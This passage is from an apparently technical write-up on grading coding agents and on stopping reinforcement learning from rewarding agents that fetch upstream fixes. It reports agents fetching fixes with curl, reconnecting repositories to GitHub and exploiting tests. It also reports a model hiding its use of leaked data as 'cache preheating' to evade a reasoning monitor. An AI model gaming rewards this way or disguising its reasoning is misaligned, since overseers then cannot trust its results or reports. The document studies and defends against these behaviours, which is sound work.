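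| What the grader does | Patch that requires linesplit 1.4.3 | Patch that adds tablelib 2.3.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps the image's packages | Fails because the old linesplit is still there | Fails because nothing installs the release |
| Reinstalls from a cache built for the reference patch | Fails unless the cache has 1.4.3 | Fails during installation |
| Reinstalls from a snapshot dated 3 March 2025 | Passes | Fails during installation |
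| Reinstalls from the live registry | Passes | Passes if the tests load the installed copy |

Grading with access to the live registry is fair to the legitimate patch, but it makes the upstream fix available again. A clean container doesn't help then, because the grader itself downloads the fix.

If the grading environment caches only the dependencies that the reference patch needs, other valid patches can fail. *Re-executing Coding-Agent Evaluations* tested such a cache on 11 SWE-Bench Pro tasks whose reference patch changes a Go module's version. The reference patch passed on all 11, but 6 of 15 other patches failed even though the benchmark had accepted them. On one task from Flipt, three models had each chosen a version of a library that the reference patch didn't use. All six patches passed after the researchers supplied the modules that each one required. The researchers excluded later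 versions of the project being repaired, since these could contain the fix.

The researchers picked these tasks because they were likely to cause trouble, so 6 wrong rejections in 15 is not a typical rate. The same study graded 59 accepted Go patches with the network off and only the image's own modules available, and none failed. But checking only that the reference patch passes would have missed all six wrong rejections, so builders who have accepted patches from earlier runs should replay those too.

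*VulnBump* reinstalls dependencies from the edited files in a fresh container with empty caches. This exposes changes that worked only in the agent's session. Thirty attempts by Claude Code failed the installation check, and 19 of them passed every other check. In one project, the agent had installed packages with an option that ignores version conflicts but had not saved the option, so the ordinary installation command failed. In another attempt, a different agent allowed a range of versions, and the installer picked one that brought in an incompatible database driver. A saved lockfile or a dated snapshot makes the installer's choice of versions repeatable.

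For most bug-fix tasks, the grader can keep the packages installed in the image unless the patch edits a dependency file. In that case, the grader should reinstall from the same cache or snapshot that the agent could use, with later releases of the target package blocked.

### What clean grading breaks

Packages the agent installs don't carry over to the grading environment, so a patch that imports one fails unless it also declares the dependency and the grader installs it. The task's instructions should therefore explain that the grader receives only the repository's changes. The harness could also let the agent run the project's existing tests on its patch in a fresh container before submitting. Similarly, *BootstrapAgent* (2026), a system for setting up repositories, makes quick trial changes in a running container, then repeats the whole setup in a fresh one to rule out success that depends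 on cached packages or generated files.

**Components that need rebuilding** are a common problem in projects with compiled code. Suppose tablelib had a reader written in C. The patch would contain the edited C file but usually not the compiled version, because git is normally set to ignore build output. The fresh container would still have the old compiled reader, so the grader would have to rebuild it before running the tests. *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (2026) gives each task a fixed build script for this purpose. The commands come from the instructions that built the image and from a recorded run of the reference patch's script.

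Discarding build output can also help a correct patch. The 13 runs in which agents rebuilt a module with the wrong copy of Node crashed in the agents' own containers. A clean container would have kept the module that came with the image, as long as the patch didn't include the rebuilt files.

Services running in the agent's container stop when the container is removed. If the tests need a database, the grader has to start it and load the initial data. An agent that repaired the database by hand will fail unless it also saved the repair as a script in the repository.

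Tests that need the network may fail if the fresh container has no connection. When Yan and colleagues graded the reference patches for all 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks under different conditions, the verdict changed for 11 because the network was closed. It changed for another four depending on the processor limits, so the grading container also needs fixed resources. Yan and colleagues therefore run the usual check of the reference patch and an empty patch under the same conditions as grading.

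If storing the files that the tests fetch isn't enough, the builder can run a local copy of the service that the tests contact. If that isn't possible, the grader can allow access to only the one address the tests need, as long as that address doesn't also serve the fix.

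## Preventing reinforcement learning from rewarding fetched fixes

A fetched fix only inflates the score on a benchmark, but in reinforcement learning the passing run is also used to update the model. If runs that fetch the fix pass more often than other runs on the same task, agents will fetch fixes more often as training continues.

### How a reward for passing becomes a reward for fetching

Many teams use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a training method that gives the model the same task several times and compares the results. *MiMo-V2.6* describes a simple form in which a run's relative reward is its reward minus the group's average. Training makes the actions in a run more likely if this number is positive and less likely if it is negative. Some versions also divide by the spread of the rewards, which doesn't change the sign.

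Suppose the model attempts the tablelib task eight times with the network open. Two runs fetch pull request 412 and pass. The other six work from the code, and two of them pass. The average reward is 0.5:

| Runs | Number | Reward | Relative reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fetched the fix and passed | 2 | 1 | +0.5 |
| Worked from the code and passed | 2 | 1 | +0.5 |
| Worked from the code and failed | 4 | 0 | −0.5 |

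Training shifts the model towards fetching, even though a fetched pass earns no more than an honest one, because the fetching runs average +0.5 and the six others average −0.17. Steps such as opening `reader.py` appear in both passing and failing runs, so their credit largely cancels out, but the request for pull request 412 appears only in passing runs, so its credit does not.

How much a run gains by fetching a fix depends on how hard the task is. If all eight runs pass, every relative reward is zero, so fetching gains nothing. If only the two fetching runs pass, the average reward is 0.25, so each fetching run gets a relative reward of +0.75 and each honest failure gets −0.25. *Online Environment Repair for Coding Agents* (Lu, Mao and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern at Tencent, where a small model was trained on tasks with exploitable tests. With no countermeasure, cheating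 emerged 2.4 times faster on hard tasks than on easy ones. The model exploited the tests instead of fetching fixes over the network, but the reward works the same way.

Choosing tasks at the edge of a model's ability can increase the incentive to fetch fixes. For Qwen3-Coder-Next, the Qwen team removed noisy failures and tasks that were too easy, to focus training on informative tasks. This is sensible, but it also favors tasks where a fetched fix is more likely to change the result.

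### What the Qwen team saw during training

The *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (March 2026) describes agents that began reconnecting their cleaned repositories to GitHub late in training. The team attributes this to the model's growing ability. Reinforcement probably contributed too, since training can reward a fetch only once the agent can carry it out, and each success then makes the next one more likely.

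Training continued with a filter blocking these requests, and the average run grew from 50 to 130 turns. The team interprets the longer runs as a sign of a new ability to work on long tasks. They checked that the filter worked by manually inspecting trajectories, which could miss a rare or disguised fetch.

*Agent Lightning v1.0* (2026) reports that agents used `wget` or `curl` during training to download upstream source code from GitHub. *One to More, More to One*, a report on training software agents, describes an audit that found agents in unrestricted pilot runs adding upstream remotes and searching public code hosts for the fix. According to The Decoder's *Zhipu AI's GLM-5.2 closes in on closed-source leaders in coding marathons*, GLM-5.2 tried to game its coding rewards more often than its predecessor, sometimes by downloading solutions with `curl`.

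In June 2026, the Qwen team published a measurement of whether such behaviour paid off. *The Verification Horizon* gives these figures for one of its models on training tasks:

| Behaviour | Share of runs | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| All runs | 100% | 59.99% |
| Solution artifact retrieval | 4.32% | 72.34% |
| External fix lookup | 7.03% | 61.69% |
| Searching the repository's history | 21.11% | 56.55% |

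The team had already removed later commits, which may be why searching the history didn't help. It had also blocked network access for tasks that didn't need it, so these rates would probably be higher with open access.

Runs with artifact retrieval earned only a small share of the reward, about 5% of all passes, but reinforcement can make a rare behaviour common. The 12-point advantage may overstate or understate how strongly training favours retrieval, because GRPO compares only runs on the same task. The advantage within each task was larger than 12 points if agents mostly retrieved fixes on hard tasks, and smaller if they mostly did so on easy ones.

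### The behaviour monitor

The Qwen team's response was a monitor that changes the reward during training. It works as a loop:

1. **Record the run.** The log runs from commands and network requests to the final patch.
2. **Compare it with a list of patterns.** Each pattern specifies the evidence to look for, what the agent could learn from the action, and how to respond. Examples include searching for the original pull request, opening an upstream diff and looking up a commit hash.
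3. **Apply a penalty.** A match triggers a token-level penalty. Tokens are the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes, so the penalty can apply to the steps that fetched the fix instead of the whole run.
4. **Update the list.** After each training interval, a reviewing agent reads a sample of runs, giving priority to those that passed or triggered the monitor. The team adds any recurring new method to the list.

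Without the last step, a list that covered GitHub but not package registries would leave training rewarding an agent for downloading tablelib 2.3.1.

The team then compared a model trained with the monitor against an unmonitored baseline on three benchmarks. A pass counts as hacked if the run triggered the monitor and as clean if it didn't. Averaged over the benchmarks, hacked passes fell from 28.57% of runs to 0.56%, and clean passes rose from 40.22% to 60.53%. Adding the two gives the ordinary test score:

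| Benchmark | Clean passes, baseline → monitored | Hacked passes, baseline → monitored | All passes, baseline → monitored |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 36.5% → 65.0% | 41.4% → 0.7% | 77.8% → 65.7% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 50.7% → 66.3% | 23.8% → 0.8% | 74.5% → 67.2% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 33.4% → 50.3% | 20.6% → 0.1% | 54.0% → 50.4% |

The ordinary score fell on all three benchmarks, so a team that looked only at test results would have preferred the model trained without the monitor.

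The rise in clean passes overstates how much the monitored model learned. The measure counts every hacked pass as a failure, although the unmonitored model could probably have solved some of those tasks without hacking. Hacked passes also include those obtained by tampering with the tests or taking other shortcuts, so the 28-point fall in hacked passes doesn't show how much network fetching declined.

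The same monitor shaped the training and measured the result, so an agent that learned a method missing from the list would have counted as clean. The reviewing agent reduces this risk but doesn't remove it. Running the coding agent on the same tasks with the network open and closed would be a useful independent check, because comparing the results doesn't require recognising how the agent got the fix.

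Detected hacking also stayed under 2% of trajectories throughout the training run for *MiMo-V2.6*. Xiaomi had used agents to look for exploitable environments beforehand, and audited trajectories during training. But a low detected rate doesn't mean the environments were free of leaks, and *Avalon-M1* reports finding leftover implementations in MiMo tasks.

### Agents that keep looking when the fix is out of reach

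In November 2026, Gui tested what models do when they have no way to look up the fix. The 20 tasks came from a private collection: ten from the Linux kernel, five from FFmpeg and five from LLVM, a set of tools for building compilers. Gui chose tasks that models solved on some attempts but not others. Eight models attempted each task three times, with Claude Opus 4.8 as a separate baseline. The agents had no access to the network or later commits, and they could read files but not edit them, so they could only propose a fix.

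On the ten FFmpeg and LLVM tasks, seven of the eight models still looked for the answer by trying to reach the upstream project over the network at least once. GLM-5.3 did so on one task and MiniMax M3.1 Flash on seven. The eighth model, Kimi K2.7 Code, didn't try on any of the ten. It only queried the installed packages on a task about a broken build, which Gui considers ordinary work.

In two of the 20 tasks, no model tried to fetch the fix. One task was to correct a malformed email address in a copyright notice, and the other was to add a missing file-type label. An agent has little reason to look up fixes this simple.

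The longest search Gui describes was by DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which was working on a bug in the Linux network code. The model reasoned that benchmark builders often copy a repository at the base commit and may leave the fix in the copy. It looked for later branches and unreferenced commits, tried the kernel project's website, then searched the disk for a packaged copy of the kernel source. It found nothing and returned to its own plan.

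### Did training teach the habit?

Gui argues that models learned this shortcut in training environments that leaked the answer, and kept trying it after the leaks were closed. Two papers document such leaks. *Avalon-M1* reports that the upstream fix was in the git history of SWE-Gym, an open collection of training tasks, and *Maco-RL* reports that agents exploited leaked implementations in its early training runs. The behaviour also became more common during the Qwen training, which fits Gui's explanation better than the idea that the habit was fully formed from the start.

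But Gui has no training records for the tested models, and the results have other plausible explanations:

- **Ordinary engineering habits.** Developers often check whether upstream has fixed a bug, and public manuals explain how to recover lost commits. A model could have learned both from text before any reinforcement learning.
- **Imitation of another model.** Companies often train new models on trajectories from older ones. *IQuest-Q1* (2026), a report on agents that work through a command line, warns that hacking can contaminate such data. Similar command sequences in models from different companies could therefore have a common source.
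- **Knowledge of benchmarks.** Public discussions of the leaks in SWE-bench go back to 2025. DeepSeek's guess about how the builders had prepared the repository could have come from reading one.
- **The set-up itself.** Agents that can't edit files or try out a repair have more reason to look elsewhere, so the read-only rule may have raised the number of searches.

Agents try to fetch fixes mostly on hard tasks, but this doesn't show which of these explanations is right. Reinforcement learning rewards fetching most on hard tasks, but any agent that looks for help when it is stuck would also fetch more often on them.

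Unclear rules are another possible cause. The ban that Ludwig and colleagues added to their prompt also worked with the network off, cutting attempts on SWE-bench Multilingual from 58.7–91.0% of runs to 9.4–13.7%, so much of the searching depended on what the models took the task to allow. But they could still have learned in training to search unless someone forbids it.

Claude Opus 4.8 was almost clean in Gui's test, and Gui concludes that recent Claude models no longer have the problem. But Jain found that the same model, when given open access, retrieved the fix in most of its successful SWE-Bench Pro runs. The two studies differ in harness, tasks, access and possibly effort, so a clean result in a sealed container is weak evidence about how a model behaves on an open network.

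A direct test would train copies of one model in leaky and sealed environments, then give them the same new tasks. Lu and colleagues ran this kind of experiment on test exploits, using Qwen3-4B. Before reinforcement learning, the model cheated in none of its runs on held-out tasks with exploitable tests. After 160 training steps in environments with the same kinds of weakness, it cheated in 83%. It also exploited leftover snapshot files in 52% of runs, a kind of leak absent from its training. A copy trained while the researchers repaired the environments didn't cheat on either kind of task.

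Leaky training can therefore create a habit that carries over to new situations. Because the experiment started from a model that had already seen 3,000 examples of cheating, it is better evidence of how training strengthens such behaviour than of how the behaviour first arises. Gui's explanation is probably right for some of the models, but confirming it for any one of them would require comparing versions saved before and after reinforcement learning.

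### What to do with a detected run

When a team catches a fetch during training, it can block the request and let the run continue, give the run zero reward, penalise it further or discard it. Applied to the two fetching runs in the tablelib example, these choices produce the following relative rewards:

| Response | Run that tried to fetch | Honest pass | Honest failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | +0.5 | +0.5 | −0.5 |
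| Block the request | Same as an honest run with the same result | +0.5 to +0.75 | −0.5 to −0.25 |
| Zero reward | −0.25 | +0.75 | −0.25 |
| Reward of −1 | −1 | +1 | 0 |
| Discard the run | No effect | +0.67 | −0.33 |

**Blocking** removes the benefit of fetching and lets the agent try to solve the task itself. On a hard task, this could produce the group's only honest pass. But a blocked fetch uses few steps, so training only weakly discourages fetching, and the agent may look for an address that the filter doesn't cover.

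Qwen3-Coder-Next's filter returns an explanation of the block. According to The Decoder, the module for GLM-5.2 instead returns a dummy response and lets the run continue, because aborted runs can destabilise training. An explanation seems better for most tasks, because a dummy response could mislead the agent about the code or suggest that the site is just down.

Giving fetched passes **zero reward** teaches the agent that they are no better than failures. *MiMo-V2.6* describes doing this when a run is confirmed to have depended on an outside or leaked answer, and correcting the reward before calculating the group's average. In the tablelib example, calculating the average first would give the honest passes +0.5 instead of +0.75. The *Beam Model Technical Report* describes a similar rule, in which a model judges passing submissions and successful hacks get zero reward.

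The main danger in penalizing fetched fixes is a false alarm, which turns an honest pass into a failure. One detector that Lu and colleagues tried gave a score of zero to more than ten times as many valid solutions as hacks, mostly because slow but correct programs timed out. A similar mistake here would be punishing an agent for installing an ordinary test tool.

Using a detector that reads the agent's reasoning can also train the agent to hide its cheating. In one of Lu and colleagues' training runs, a model read the agent's reasoning and code, and flagged attempts got zero reward. The agent explicitly admitted tampering much less often and began to describe its use of leaked test data as "cache preheating". After step 67, the detector caught fewer than 1% of the hacks. For fetched fixes, it is safer to base the reward on network logs and server responses, which an agent can't change by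 describing its actions differently.

**An extra penalty** makes fetching score worse than an honest failure. This discourages fetching more strongly, but on hard tasks it can also reinforce unsuccessful work. Suppose the only passing runs in a group of eight are two that fetched the fix. If each gets −1 and the six honest failures get 0, the average is −0.25, so each honest failure is reinforced with an advantage of +0.25. Penalising only the tokens of the fetch avoids much of this. *MiMo-V2.6* describes a similar rule for faulty tool calls, which gives the faulty step no credit in a passing run and an extra penalty in a failing one.

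**Discarding** the run keeps the fetched fix from being rewarded, but doesn't teach the model that fetching is wrong. It suits uncertain cases, because a false alarm wastes one run instead of punishing good work. *IQuest-Q1* uses it for confirmed hacks too. If agents fetch often, a team loses much of its computing time, and the hardest tasks may have no passing runs to learn from.

Lu and colleagues compared several responses using the same detector. The last column counts new tasks that the trained model solved honestly at least once in eight attempts:

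| Response to a flagged run | Average hacking rate during training | New tasks solved honestly |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.9% | 21.7% |
| Zero reward | 0.14% | 38.3% |
| Discard the run | 0.23% | 40.0% |
| Drop the whole task | 44.6% | 21.7% |
| Repair the environment | 0.06% | 46.7% |

Dropping every task with a flagged run was clearly a mistake, because it removed 251 of the 256 tasks by step 55 and left the model to train on the five whose leaks the detector had not flagged. Zero reward and discarding did about equally well. Repair did best, but each row is a single training run with one small model, so the order of the top three could change in a repeat.

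In a repair, the flagged run keeps its reward and the team fixes the environment for later runs. Lu and colleagues accepted a repair only if the exploit then failed and known good solutions still passed. For a fetched fix, the team would block the address or remove tablelib 2.3.1 from the package mirror, then check that the reference patch still passes. Repairs continue during training, and the *Avalon-M1* team merged 305 fixes across 114 environment repositories during its run.

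A sensible approach to bug-fix training is to close known routes to upstream fixes before training starts and block new ones with a clear message as they appear. Runs labelled *attempted* can keep their normal reward. A run labelled *obtained* should get zero reward if the patch is shown to depend on the fetched fix. If the patch only might depend on it, discarding the run is safer.

If the reward penalizes upstream lookup, the prompt should also forbid it. Otherwise, training may teach the agent to avoid published fixes even when a user wants one. A team could also include tasks whose prompts allow lookup, so that the agent learns to follow the instruction in each case, though none of these studies tests combining the two kinds of task.

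Closing the network late in training may not undo a model's habit of fetching fixes. Lu and colleagues took a model that had already learned to cheat and continued its training in repaired environments. Cheating on the training tasks fell from 88% to zero within two steps, but after 80 steps the model still cheated in 86% of its runs on new tasks that had the old weaknesses. A model first trained with open access therefore needs to be tested on an open network, because a test in a sealed environment can't show whether it would still fetch the fix.
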